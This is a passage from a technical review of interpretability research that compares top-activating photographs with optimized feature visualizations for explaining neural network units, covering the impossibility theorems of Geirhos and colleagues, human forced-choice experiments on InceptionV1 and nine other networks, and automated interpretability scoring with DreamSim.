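In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) found a similar problem in a network that classifies photographs of scenes. They used an automatic method that labels a neuron with the object that activates it highly, and ran it on two photo collections, ADE20k and Pascal. Of 123 neurons, 60 got very different labels. Neuron 239, for example, was labeled pool table using ADE20k and horse using Pascal. The label from one collection usually scored below the method's threshold in the other, which suggests that most of these neurons don't simply respond to both objects. The collections also differ in content. For example, dogs appear in 12% of Pascal but only 0.5% of ADE20k.

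Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using data similar to the network's training data. This is sensible advice for studying ordinary behavior, but a unit's apparent meaning can still vary within the training data. For example, Google trained BERT on Wikipedia and books, and neuron 221 seems to mean different things in the two.

Researchers have drawn different lessons from the BERT study. *Neuron to Graph* (2023) cites it as a reason to use varied datasets. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) follows that advice by using the Pile, a large collection of smaller datasets, and checks that the top prompts come from at least two of them, but concedes that the illusion could still occur. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) describes the seemingly interpretable BERT neurons as artifacts of a particular dataset. This is somewhat harsher than the original study, which found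 trends that held across all four of its datasets. *Position* (2026), which argues for studying how networks change during training, draws the lesson that explanations can create an illusion of understanding if researchers check them only on the data that produced them.

Thompson and colleagues see the study as a reason to optimize prompts, since the strongest triggers may not be in the data. They examined a neuron in the language model Pythia-12B that responds to phrases like "for example" and "i.e.". Their search showed that it also responds to the misspelling "exmaple", and that "i.e. for example" activates it more strongly than either phrase alone. The neuron does respond to these strings, but they are rare in ordinary text.

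It is less clear how far the problem extends to dictionary features. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025) looked for features that indicate whether a question is answerable, and the features that performed best on one dataset varied greatly in performance on others. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) cites a "refusal" feature that researchers identified on chat conversations but that failed to generalize to web text. However, Templeton and colleagues trained their features on text alone and found that the features also respond to images of the same things, though the team calls this finding very preliminary.

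In *From Input to Output*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) describe a feature of the language model Gemma 2. Neuronpedia stores 45 examples for this feature, most of them dominated by the word "the". They fed the model nearly all of the 256,000 tokens in its vocabulary, one at a time. The feature responded to 22 of them, including "Nei" and "Nella", Italian for "in the", and none of the 22 appeared in the stored examples. The tokens may well occur in the text that Neuronpedia searched. If so, the problem is the selection of examples, not the dataset.

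Real text still gave the better starting point on average. Liu and colleagues measured how well explanations predicted which new prompts would activate a feature, across 100 features. After several rounds of refinement, explanations that started from Neuronpedia's examples scored 91.4%, and those that started from single tokens scored 88.5%. Single tokens lack context, and one feature didn't respond to any token on its own but did respond to words like "flawless" after "Despite".

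### Real inputs that are still extreme

The argument from natural inputs supports taking examples from the data the network normally processes, but not taking only those that activate a unit most. Defenders of real examples often treat the two as the same. A unit's top nine photographs are real inputs, but they are also among the least typical in the dataset.

The BERT study shows how unusual the top-activating examples can be. One Quora question, about a lyric in a Dr. Dre song, was in the top ten for 56 of the 768 neurons. It was also one of the three questions farthest, on average, from all the others in the dataset. The most distant 1% of questions filled 48% of all top-ten places. But Bolukbasi and colleagues still found the illusion after removing the most distant 10%.

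For text, the way researchers present an example can make it even less typical. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined Neuronpedia's stored examples for the language model GPT-2 small, which are 17-token snippets cut around the strongest activation. In 91% of them, that activation falls on the middle token. Chen had a commercial model predict activations from a feature's written explanation. For 44 of 49 features, its predictions were better on these snippets than on passages cut at random positions. The difference seemed to come from the snippets' length, not their centering.

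Weaker activations can have quite different causes. For the Pythia neuron that responds to "for example", activations above 5 come fairly consistently from that phrase, but many other kinds of prompt produce activations up to 5.

The experiment by Borowski and colleagues, which prompted the question about natural images, has the same limitation. Each trial paired a photograph that activated the unit very strongly with one that activated it very weakly, and participants learned to tell them apart. Borowski and colleagues chose these extremes to measure the best performance people could achieve, and they caution that the results may not hold for less extreme images.

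## The case that no set of extremes is enough

Critics of both methods argue that you can infer little about a function's other values from where it peaks. If they are right, it hardly matters whether the input that produces the peak is a photograph or a synthetic image.

### Two units with the same extremes

Suppose a unit's only input is the brightness of one pixel, a number $x$ between 0 and 1, and compare two such units:

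$$g(x)=\begin{cases}1.8x & x\le 0.5\\ 0.8+0.2x & x>0.5\end{cases}\qquad\qquad h(x)=\begin{cases}0.2x & x\le 0.5\\ 1.8x-0.8 & x>0.5\end{cases}$$

Both $g$ and $h$ have their minimum of 0 at $x=0$ and their maximum of 1 at $x=1$. At the midpoint, $g$ is 0.9 and $h$ is 0.1. Someone who sees only the extremes has the same information about both units, so they have to make the same guess for both. A guess of 0.5 at the midpoint is wrong by 0.4 in either case, and any other guess is further off for one of them. At every brightness from about 0.28 to 0.72, $g$ is closer to its maximum and $h$ is closer to its minimum, so the extremes aren't even enough to tell which of the two a unit's activation is closer to.

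Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, warn that people tend to assume, without checking, that a visualization is "representative of the neuron's behavior". In an example they take from the machine learning researcher Ferenc Huszár, a neuron responds to random noise, like the static on an old television, but its optimized input may be a plain gray square.

This can happen if the activation measures how probable an image is as a sample of noise, where every pixel varies independently around medium gray. The most probable image is then solid medium gray. With 10,000 pixels and a standard deviation of 1 per pixel, nearly all noise images lie at a distance of 98 to 102 from that gray image, so the image that activates the neuron most is far from nearly all the images it normally responds to.

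### The theorems of Geirhos and colleagues

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, prove general versions of this argument. An input in their setup is a list of $d$ numbers between 0 and 1, such as pixel values, and a unit is a function $f$ from inputs to activations, also scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The visualization map reduces the unit to its extremes:

$$\Phi(f) = (x_{\min},\ x_{\max},\ f_{\min},\ f_{\max}).$$

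Suppose a set of extremes contains the inputs that produce a unit's lowest and highest activations, along with those two activation values. Methods used in practice can provide less, because gradient ascent may stop at a local peak and a grid of top photographs shows only one end of the range.

A decoder $D$ is any rule that turns these four items into a guess about the activation at every input. It could be a formula or a person looking at the pictures. Geirhos and colleagues measure its error at the input where the guess is worst:

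$$\|f-D(\Phi(f))\|_\infty = \sup_x |f(x)-D(\Phi(f))(x)|.$$

**Proposition 1.** There is a decoder whose error is at most half the unit's range, whatever the unit:

$$\|f-D(\Phi(f))\|_\infty \le \frac{f_{\max}-f_{\min}}{2}.$$

This decoder ignores the images and always guesses the value halfway between the minimum and the maximum.

**Theorem 1.** No decoder can guarantee anything better. For any decoder $D$ and any unit $f$ in a class $\mathcal G$, the same class contains a unit $f'$ with $\Phi(f')=\Phi(f)$ and

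$$\|f'-D(\Phi(f'))\|_\infty \ge \frac{f'_{\max}-f'_{\min}}{2}.$$

The theorem holds whether $\mathcal G$ contains all functions, only neural networks, only trained neural networks, only functions made of straight pieces, or only monotonic functions.

The proof uses a more extreme version of $g$ and $h$. One function stays at the minimum until halfway between $x_{\min}$ and $x_{\max}$ and then climbs, while the other has already reached the maximum by that point, so the two differ there by the full range. The decoder receives the same extremes for both and returns a single guess, which must be at least half the range away from one of them. These functions are flat at the ends, so each reaches its extremes at many inputs and the map has to select one. A pair shaped like $g$ and $h$ avoids such ties and can bring the error arbitrarily close to half the range.

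Both functions consist of a few straight pieces, and a large enough neural network can compute any such function exactly, so the result also applies to networks. Knowing that the network was trained doesn't rule out either function, because Geirhos and colleagues describe training data for each one that it would fit as well as any function could.

**Theorem 2** concerns a coarser prediction, whether $f(x)$ is closer to the maximum or to the minimum. Let $m=(f_{\max}+f_{\min})/2$ be the halfway value, and let $\mathbf 1_{f>m}$ be 1 where the activation is above it and 0 elsewhere. For any decoder and any unit $f$ that isn't constant, the class contains a unit $f'$ with the same visualization and

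$$\left\|\mathbf 1_{f'>m}-\mathbf 1_{D(\Phi(f'))>m}\right\|_\infty = 1.$$

The decoder puts at least one input on the wrong side of the halfway value. This theorem covers the same classes as Theorem 1, as well as convex functions.

### Which assumptions help

Geirhos and colleagues ask, for each of ten classes of functions, whether someone who knows that a unit belongs to the class can reliably predict $f(x)$ from the unit's extremes.

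| What one knows about the unit | Exact value? | Value within a small error? | Closer to maximum or minimum? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (a black box) | No | No | No |
| It is a neural network | No | No | No |
| It is a trained neural network | No | No | No |
| It changes no faster than a known rate $L$ (Lipschitz) | No | No | Only for small $L$ |
| It consists of straight pieces (piecewise affine) | No | No | No |
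| It only rises, or only falls, as its inputs grow (monotonic) | No | No | No |
| It is convex, curving upward like a bowl | No | No | No |
| It is affine (a weighted sum plus a constant), with several inputs | No | No | No |
| It is affine, with one input | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| It is constant | Yes | Yes | Yes |

No set of extremes is enough in the sense that, apart from a few special cases, every unit in the class has a counterpart with identical extremes, and a decoder that predicts the unit correctly will be badly wrong about the counterpart. Individual predictions can still succeed, because for any given unit some decoder will happen to guess correctly.

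Some of the stronger assumptions do reduce the uncertainty. A convex function can't rise above the straight line between its minimum and maximum, and for this class Geirhos and colleagues can prove only an error of a quarter of the range instead of half. If the maximum rate of change $L$ is known, the uncertainty depends on how large $L$ is. If $L$ is only just large enough for the activation to get from its minimum to its maximum, the activation must rise in a straight line. If $L$ is twice that, the activation can rise early or late, and the error can again be half the range.

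The failure for affine functions is more surprising, because they are about as simple as functions get. Two points determine a line, so one input causes no trouble. With two pixels, consider

$$f_a(x_1,x_2) = a\,x_1+(1-a)(1-x_2), \qquad 0<a<1.$$

For any value of $a$, the activation is lowest, at 0, when the first pixel is black and the second is white, and highest, at 1, when the colors are swapped. If both pixels are white, the activation is $a$, which could be anything between 0 and 1. The extremes show that the first pixel raises the activation and the second lowers it, but not how much each matters.

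This depends on how one limits the inputs. In the example, each pixel has its own limits, so the optimum sets every pixel to one of them. Erhan and colleagues instead limited the input's overall size, which makes the optimum a scaled copy of the unit's weights and so shows how much each pixel matters. Geirhos and colleagues note that regularization could make affine units predictable from their extremes, but they suggest no similarly simple remedy for the other classes.

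Geirhos and colleagues add that the theorems can be extended to natural exemplars, because two functions made of straight pieces can share their five or ten highest peaks and still differ greatly, even near those peaks. They also built working networks whose optimized images are unrelated to how the units respond to natural images.

### Rare strong responses and common moderate ones

Counting responses raises a similar worry without any theorems. Suppose a dataset has 100,000 images. Of these, 100 show dogs and activate a unit at about 9, another 5,000 show cars and activate it at about 5, and the rest leave it near zero. The top 100 images are all dogs, so someone who looks at only the top nine could conclude that the unit is a dog detector. That conclusion would miss the cars, which account for 5,000 of the 5,100 strong responses (98%) and 25,000 of the 25,900 points of summed activation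 (about 97%).

Looking a little further down the ranking would reveal the cars. If a researcher drew nine images at random from the top 5%, all nine would be cars about 83% of the time. *CLIP-Dissect* (2022), which introduces an automatic method of labeling neurons, includes a similar check on two image classifiers. Even for the most interpretable neurons, the labels fit images from the top 0.1% of activations well, but images from the top 1% and 5% began to show things only slightly related to the label.

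However, a dataset may run out of images of a particular thing. If it contains only 100 images of dogs, most of the top 1% must show something else, even if the unit barely responds to it. *CLIP-Dissect* mentions this as a likely reason for the result. The example with cars requires both that the subject changes further down the ranking and that the cars activate the unit more than half as strongly as the dogs do.

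The importance of an activation of 5 also depends on what the rest of the network does with it. If the next layer only multiplies the activation by a weight, cars supply 97% of the unit's total contribution. But if the next layer subtracts 6 and replaces negative results with zero, each dog contributes 3 and each car nothing, so the top nine show everything the network uses. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods* (2024) reports a test that masked different ranges of a layer's activations to measure how much each range affected the predictions. The paper concludes that networks use activations of every size, though some ranges matter less and have vague labels, such as "sky or blue", that most neurons share. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) reports that, in one network, the 100 inputs that activated a neuron most accounted for only about 1.5% of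 its impact.

Researchers often check a label by showing people the top images and asking whether it fits. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, point out that this measures only recall, the share of the unit's strong responses that the label covers. Their example is a unit that responds to pets and a dataset of six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The labels "pet" and "animal" both get perfect recall because they cover all three strong responses. People would have to see the bear, the monkey and the flamingo to find out that "animal" is too broad.

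Raters would misjudge the unit that responds to dogs and cars in two ways. They would give "dog" a perfect score, though it covers only 2% of the strong responses. They would also accept "animal", though the unit barely responds to a horse. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) criticizes rating studies for both errors and recommends measuring the correlation between label and activation across all inputs. Oikarinen and colleagues tested whether the scores from 18 methods fell when a correct label was made too narrow or too broad. Only five methods, including correlation, passed both tests.

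### What a random sample can guarantee

A random sample of ordinary inputs does come with a guarantee. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, consider a researcher who has a fixed list of $|C|$ possible labels and $n$ inputs drawn at random from the data. For each label, the researcher measures how often it agrees with the unit, meaning that the label applies and the unit is active, or neither. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the measured agreement of every label is within

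$$r=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2|C|/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of its true value. With 1,000 labels, 10,000 images and $\delta=0.05$, $r$ is about 0.023. The label that scores best in the sample then agrees with the unit almost as often as the best label on the list, within $2r$, or about 4.6 percentage points. This requires no knowledge of the unit at all, which may be a black box.

The comparison with Theorem 1 isn't quite fair, because agreement is an average and the theorem concerns the worst input. A random sample can't rule out an unexpected value at an input outside the sample. But extremes also fail when error is averaged over inputs. Suppose one unit stays near 0 until just before $x=1$ and another jumps to nearly 1 just after $x=0$. They have the same extremes, yet they differ by almost the full range at nearly every input. Every decoder would therefore be off by almost half the range on average for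 at least one of them, while a few random inputs would tell them apart.

Random samples can miss rare responses, though. A sample of 1,000 images from the dataset with dogs and cars would contain about 50 cars but on average only one dog, and about 37% of such samples would contain no dogs. The nine images that activate the unit most would include dogs.

Agreement is also a lenient measure for a unit that is rarely active. A label that never applies would agree with the same unit on 94.9% of images. A stricter score divides the number of images where the label applies and the unit is active by the number where at least one of these is true. Yan and colleagues also give a guarantee for this score, but its precision depends on how many sampled images fall in the second group, so rarely active units need much larger samples.

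### From worst cases to real networks

The theorems describe worst cases. They show that a misleading counterpart exists for almost every unit, but not that training ever produces it. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge this, but answer that their counterexamples are very simple functions with many variants, not convoluted ones that training would never find. How often training finds such functions is an open problem, and they think solving it would require a detailed understanding of which networks training on realistic data tends to produce.

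Real networks are also far from arbitrary functions. Machine learning has its own impossibility results, the "no free lunch" theorems. According to one, every learning method is right only 50% of the time on unseen examples, averaged over all possible ways of sorting things into two classes. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) explain why learning works anyway. Nearly all of those possible problems have no pattern, but real data can usually be produced by a short computer program. Neural networks are also biased toward simplicity, and even untrained language models with random weights favored simpler sequences. By analogy, a decoder only needs to work for the kinds of unit that occur in trained networks, not for every conceivable unit.

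The analogy is limited because simplicity doesn't help to choose between $g$ and $h$. They are equally simple, since $h(x)=1-g(1-x)$ is $g$ flipped both horizontally and vertically. A preference for simplicity would favor a straight line over both, but that assumes the activation falls off evenly with distance from the peak, which the critics doubt. Trained networks also contain polysemantic neurons, so a bias toward simple solutions in the network as a whole doesn't make every unit simple.

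A stronger reply is that people do predict activations from extremes, as the participants in the experiment by Borowski and colleagues did far more often than chance. At first sight this contradicts Theorem 2. Geirhos and colleagues explain in an appendix why it doesn't. The theorem allows a particular decoder, such as a human observer, to suit a particular unit. But for each unit that the observer predicts correctly, there is a possible unit with the same visualization that the observer would get wrong, and they know of no way to tell in advance which of the two one is looking at. The task was also easier than the one in the theorem, because the test photographs were themselves extremes. (Geirhos and colleagues suggest that photographs helped participants more than optimized images did because networks process the two differently.)

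This removes the contradiction, but it also makes the theorem matter less in practice. If people do well on one unit after another, the units that would fool them can't be very common among those tested, at least when the test images are extreme. Geirhos and colleagues ask whether the training data or the training procedure might favor units that people read correctly. The theorems still rule out trusting a unit's extremes without other evidence about the unit. On their conference poster, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues recommend feature visualization for exploring a network and generating hypotheses, not for confirming them.

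Some real units may be close to affine. *Letting the neural code speak* describes visual neurons whose responses to natural images are graded and approximately linear, and depend on similarity to both a preferred and a non-preferred feature. For such neurons, the most and least activating images together could be a good guide to the responses in between. The images in that study all had the same overall size within the region a neuron responds to, and under this kind of limit the extremes reveal an affine unit's weights.

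If linearity makes extremes informative, people should find more linear units easier to interpret. Geirhos and colleagues tested this on 84 units of InceptionV1 with scores from human experiments. For each unit, they started from its 20 most activating photographs and ran 512 steps of gradient ascent. They measured how much the gradient changed direction from one step to the next, since the gradient of a linear unit never changes direction. People did better on units whose gradient changed direction less at the very beginning, with a rank correlation of −0.36. Over all 512 steps, the correlation weakened to −0.13, which could easily be due to chance. Another measure, how far the path strayed from a straight line, showed almost no correlation (0.02). Geirhos and colleagues call the evidence preliminary.

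## Which kind of extreme helps people predict responses to natural images

The theorems are about units that could exist. How well people can predict the responses of trained units has to be tested. Borowski and colleagues ran the first such test for units inside a network, and most later human studies of the question have reused their design.

### The forced-choice task

The task was a *two-alternative forced choice*, in which participants had to pick one of two options, so guessing would give 50% correct. Each trial used one channel of InceptionV1. One side of the screen showed nine *reference images* that activate the channel very strongly, and the other side showed nine that activate it very weakly. Between them were two photographs, the *query images*, one from each end of the channel's range. Participants had to click on the one that activates the channel strongly and rate their confidence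 from 1 to 3. They had no time limit and saw the right answer after every trial.

The references were photographs in some blocks of trials and optimized images in others. The optimized images were made with the method from *Feature Visualization*, which was used to increase the unit's activation for the strongly activating references and to decrease it for the weakly activating ones. The queries were always photographs.

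Ten people familiar with convolutional networks took part in Experiment I. It covered 45 channels from all nine Inception modules (the blocks of layers that make up most of the network) and included a third condition with no references. Each participant answered 45 main trials per condition, giving 450 answers per condition. Experiment II had 10 expert and 13 lay participants and covered 80 channels. It varied how many references people saw (one or nine of each kind) and whether they saw the weakly activating ones. The experimenter told lay participants that the images were a computer program's "favorite images."

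### Results for InceptionV1

| References shown | Photographs | Optimized images |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment I: nine strong and nine weak | 92% | 82% |
| Experiment II: nine strong and nine weak | 91% | 72% |
| Experiment II: one strong | 73% | 64% |

Without reference images, participants' predictions were close to chance, so both kinds of image helped. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, defines the utility of an explanation as the share of predictions people get right with it minus the share they get right without it. By that measure, the utility in Experiment I was about 42 percentage points for photographs and about 32 for optimized images.

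Raw percentages understate the gap because they include many correct guesses. If a participant either knows the answer or flips a coin, 92% correct means knowing the answer in 84% of trials, 82% means knowing it in 64%, and 72% means knowing it in 44%. Real participants surely had hunches in between, but by this estimate people in the second experiment knew the answer nearly twice as often with photographs as with optimized images.

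The result for photographs hardly changed between the experiments, but the result for optimized images fell by ten points. Borowski and colleagues call the second result a replication and don't explain the drop. Including lay people probably didn't cause it, since experts did no better than they did. The choice of channels may have mattered more, because three quarters of those in Experiment II were new and none were among the channels that the researchers had picked by hand for Experiment I because they looked easy to interpret. The two experiments establish the direction of the difference between photographs and optimized images much better than its size.

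People often worry that published visualizations are hand-picked, because authors naturally show their best ones. In Experiment I, participants did slightly better on the hand-picked channels than on random ones, but the difference wasn't significant for either kind of reference. Pooling the two kinds gave a significant effect (p = 0.035), so hand-picking may have a small effect. Photographs helped participants more than visualizations did on the hand-picked channels too.

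Photographs also helped more than optimized images in most layers, including low ones that respond to colors or stripes. For one early channel, Borowski and colleagues remark that the direction of the stripes was surprisingly clear in the photographs and surprisingly unclear in the optimized images. One might have expected optimized images to do better in low layers, since a stripe is easy to draw and photographs contain much else.

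The averages obscure large differences between channels. For one channel, only four of ten participants answered correctly with optimized images, compared with nine of ten with photographs. For another, the result was reversed. Ten answers per channel are too few for a firm conclusion, but they suggest that someone with access to both kinds of image should look at both.

Participants were slower and less certain with optimized images, and their opinions of these images varied widely. Before the experiments, each participant rated how well a set of optimized images explained a set of strongly activating photographs, on a scale from −100 to +100, and the average rating was neutral. In Experiment II, participants rated the images again at the end, and the ratings had risen significantly for only one of three channels. Borowski and colleagues report that they were often surprised that participants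 had found the right image.

The optimized images differed from the photographs in activation strength as well as realism. They activated their channels about ten times as strongly, so participants who saw them had to draw conclusions about photographs from images far outside the photographs' activation range. The researchers tried stopping the optimization as soon as it matched the photographs' activation, but the resulting images had little contrast and showed hardly anything meaningful, so they didn't give a usable comparison.

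### Nine networks

Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test on nine networks because InceptionV1 is old and the standard method for making optimized images was developed on it. The networks ranged in size from InceptionV1 itself, with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Some were trained on about a million labeled photographs and others on 400 million captioned images. Two were vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and process them together instead of sliding detectors across the image.

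The study recruited crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk and covered 767 units. For each network, the researchers picked 84 units at random, drawing first a layer and then a unit within it so that later layers, which have more units, would not dominate the sample. Thirty people responded for each unit. Of more than 130,000 responses, 76,000 passed the quality checks, which excluded, among others, people who finished in under 135 seconds and people who chose the image in the same position, upper or lower, in more than 90% of trials.

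The main comparison used what the paper calls the easy condition, in which the queries come from the two ends of the training set. The researchers ranked the photographs by activation, took the top 180 as a pool of references, and used the next 20 as strong queries. They chose the weak images the same way from the bottom of the ranking. ImageNet's training set has about 1.28 million photographs, so the 200 strong images are the top 0.016%.

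People were right about 80% of the time for every network when the references were photographs. They did worse with optimized images in all seven networks where the researchers tested both. The researchers left out optimized images for the two vision transformers because they knew of no generally accepted way to make them. The one published procedure added so much random noise at each step that they considered it effectively a random search.

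The recipe's settings could have been a problem for the other networks, since the best number of steps and the best amount of variety among the nine images differed even between units in the same layer. Zimmermann and colleagues set both for each unit separately, with as much variety as possible while still matching the strongest photograph. This should also have kept the activations closer to the natural range than in the earlier study, yet photographs still helped people more. The tenfold difference in activation therefore probably doesn't fully explain the gap.

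One network was a version of ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples. Such a network should respond less to the fine patterns that make optimized images noisy, so its optimized images should be clearer. People were substantially more accurate with these images than with those from the ordinary ResNet-50, and significantly more accurate than with those from every other network except InceptionV1. This supports the idea that noise is part of what makes optimized images less helpful. But photographs still helped far more, as they did for the other networks.

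People's confidence was also a less reliable guide to their accuracy with optimized images than with photographs. With photographs, confident answers were right more often than unconfident ones in almost every network, but with optimized images this was true of two networks at most. A person who misreads a set of photographs may therefore at least feel unsure, while a clear impression from an optimized image is weak evidence that the impression is correct.

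Units that people understood well from photographs weren't reliably the ones they understood well from optimized images. Scores for the two kinds of image were moderately correlated in a few networks, but there was no general pattern. It is therefore hard to call a unit "interpretable" without saying which kind of image was used to explain it.

### A similarity model takes the test

Testing people is expensive. The study of nine networks cost about $12,000 and covered a tiny fraction of their units. In *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024) replaced the participants with DreamSim, a model that estimates how similar two images look to a person. DreamSim uses several vision networks to turn each image into a list of numbers, then compares the lists. Its developers adjusted the networks to agree with human judgments of similarity.

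Call the strong references $E^+$, the weak references $E^-$, and the similarity of two images $f(q,e)$. The procedure first computes how similar a query $q$ is, on average, to a set of $K$ references:

$$s(q,E)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{e\in E} f(q,e).$$

The difference $\Delta(q)=s(q,E^+)-s(q,E^-)$ is positive if the query looks more like the strong references than the weak ones. With $q^+$ as the strong query and $q^-$ as the weak one, the estimated probability of a correct answer is

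$$p=\sigma\big(\alpha\,[\Delta(q^+)-\Delta(q^-)]\big),\qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

Suppose the strong query has a similarity of 0.50 to the strong references and 0.30 to the weak ones, and the weak query has 0.35 and 0.40. Then $\Delta$ is 0.20 for the strong query and −0.05 for the weak one. The difference of 0.25 is positive, so $p$ is above one half. If the references don't help separate the queries, the difference is zero and $p$ is one half, the same as guessing. The only free parameter, $\alpha$, determines how quickly $p$ approaches 1 as the difference grows. The researchers fitted it to the human scores of 5% of the units. The average of $p$ over 20 trials is the unit's *Machine Interpretability Score*.

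Across the units that people had already judged, the machine score had a correlation of 0.80 with the human score. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel estimate that the highest achievable correlation was about 0.82, because each human score rests on only about 30 answers and is therefore noisy. For averages over whole networks, where the noise mostly cancels out, the correlation was 0.98. Two older similarity measures did almost equally well on whole networks but clearly worse on single units.

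They also made predictions in advance by computing the score for every untested unit in InceptionV1 and ResNet-50. They then picked the 42 highest-scoring and 42 lowest-scoring units in each network and recruited 236 new participants. People did best on the highest-scoring units, worse on random units, and worst on the lowest-scoring units. The correlation on these new data was 0.85.

Without the need for human participants, the researchers could score more than 70 million units in 835 networks, using photographs as the references. They estimate that human testing on this scale would have cost more than a billion dollars. Average scores for the networks ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, with InceptionV1 the highest. Networks that classified photographs more accurately tended to have lower scores (a correlation of −0.54). Much of the difference between networks came from their lowest-scoring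 units, some of which scored barely above chance.

The researchers tracked a ResNet-50's average score over 100 passes through its training data. The score was above chance before training, apparently because units with random weights respond to color, which makes their extreme images easy to match. It jumped to about 0.93 after the first pass, then declined as the network got better at its task. The researchers hypothesize that the network first learns simple detectors for things like colors and basic shapes and later replaces them with more complicated ones. Units therefore score higher when their extreme images look alike, whether or not the units do anything useful.

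### Whether the task favors photographs

The success of DreamSim, a similarity model, bears on the complaint that photographs have an unfair advantage as references when the queries are photographs too. DreamSim only compares pictures, with no information about what a unit computes, and this is nearly enough to predict which units people will find easy. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel also ran it with optimized images as references, without changing any settings, and its network averages again followed the human ones closely (a correlation of 0.95). Like people, DreamSim did worse with optimized images, scoring only up to about 0.7, compared with about 0.9 for photographs.

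Much of the photographs' advantage could therefore come from their resemblance to the query images. If the strong references and the strong query for the unit that responds to feathers all show birds in greenery, a participant can match bird with bird without thinking about feathers. An optimized image showing only feathers might give a better idea of what the unit responds to but still be harder to match with a photograph of a small bird in a tree.

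Borowski and colleagues anticipated part of this. They point out that explanations are mainly supposed to cover natural inputs. They also note that supporters of feature visualization had presented it as a strength that the method isn't limited to natural images, because this was supposed to show more precisely what a unit is sensitive to. That extra precision doesn't help people understand how a unit behaves on photographs if they can't use it to predict the unit's responses to them.

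This reply is a good one for the question of ordinary behavior, since people who match a bird with a bird still predict correctly. Using optimized images as queries wouldn't be any fairer. It would probably reverse the result for the same reason, and it wouldn't measure how well people predict responses to photographs. But the experiment still doesn't test whether people have found the cause of a response. A separate task with partly covered photographs addresses that.

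Participants can also solve the task without understanding what a unit responds to. Some said that they looked for the query that matched the weak references and chose the other one. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) measured how well this strategy works in *Capability ≠ Interpretability* by replacing the strong references with photographs from the middle of the ranking, number 25,000 out of 50,000, which should reveal almost nothing about what activates the unit. People were still right in 60.0% of trials for ResNet-50 and in 53.6% for a vision transformer, ViT-B/32.

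This matters most when comparing networks. In the earlier study, people scored 83% for ResNet-50 and 80% for ViT-B/32. Measured from the new baselines, however, the gain is larger for ViT-B/32, at about 26 points compared with 23 for ResNet-50.

Elimination matters less for the comparison between photographs and optimized images. Experiment II included trials without weak references, where elimination was impossible, and participants still did better with photographs. Elimination may have widened the gap, though, which was 9 points with a single strong reference and 19 points with the full set. But the full set also had nine strong references instead of one, so we can't tell from these two figures alone how much of the increase came from the weak references.

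### Queries from the two ends

Every result so far concerns queries from the far ends of the range. In Borowski and colleagues' experiments, the strong query ranked between 91st and 110th among 50,000 photographs in trials with nine references, and the weak query was one of the bottom 20. Two photographs drawn at random would be at least this far apart about once in 570,000 draws. The 92% is therefore an upper bound on what people learned about these channels from photographs, and the 82% is an upper bound on what they learned from optimized images made by this method.

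A participant could score perfectly on such pairs without understanding the unit's ordinary behavior. The unit from the previous section, for example, responds strongly to rare dogs and moderately to common cars. A participant who thought it was a dog detector would pass every trial, because the strong query would always be a dog and the weak query would never be a car. Participants also only have to judge which of two activations is higher, not how high either is, so they can do well without knowing how often the unit fires or how quickly its response falls off.

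Using extreme queries affects the lead of photographs over optimized images less, since both groups faced the same kind of query. But the lead may not be as large for less extreme queries, and it can't be large if neither kind of image helps much. When Zimmermann and colleagues used slightly less extreme queries, at the 99th percentile, accuracy dropped sharply with photographs and came close to chance with optimized images.

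### Newer methods and dictionary features

The optimized images in these comparisons were made with a method published in 2017, and methods have improved since. Görgün and colleagues developed VITAL, which matches the internal statistics of real images. To compare it with other methods, they used CLIP, a network trained on images and captions, to classify each optimized image for a class unit by the category it was supposed to show. For ResNet-50, CLIP's classification was correct for 67% of VITAL's images, 13% of those made with MACO and 7% of those made with the 2017 method, compared with 69% of real photographs. The 2017 method evidently does badly on this network, so the comparison across seven networks may underrate what optimization can achieve.

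In their main user study, 58 people also preferred VITAL. But the study compared optimized images with one another. For units inside the network, participants rated how well each optimized image reflected the natural image patches that activate the unit most, so the test could not show an optimized image to be better than photographs. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports a test of MACO with 174 participants, but it used the task with partly covered photographs.

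VITAL might well close some of the gap in a forced-choice test. If references are useful because they resemble the queries, images with the statistics of photographs should help more than images without them. It would be odd to credit that improvement to optimization, though, because the method starts from the same photographs it would be compared with.

Machine scores suggest that dictionary features help where the original units are hard to interpret, at least when photographs serve as the explanation. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel trained sparse autoencoders on a layer of InceptionV1 whose units averaged 0.912. The features scored between about 0.90 and 0.92, so there was little or no gain. In a ResNet-50 layer whose units scored 0.854, the features reached up to 0.922. The researchers describe the analysis as exploratory, and it didn't compare photographs with optimized images.

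Colin and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on six vision transformers and tested how well people understood the resulting dictionary features, analyzing 13,400 responses from 377 participants. For each feature, people saw an optimized image made with MACO, nine photographs that activate the feature strongly, and heatmaps marking where it fires in each photograph. Some participants then clicked on the place in a new photograph where they expected the feature to fire, while others described the feature in words. On a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is the best possible click, the median scores for the six networks ranged from 71 to 86. Because everyone saw the optimized image, photographs and heatmaps together, the results don't show how much each contributed.

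People's confidence was again a poor guide. They felt surest about the features of DINOv2, the network with the lowest score for clicking.

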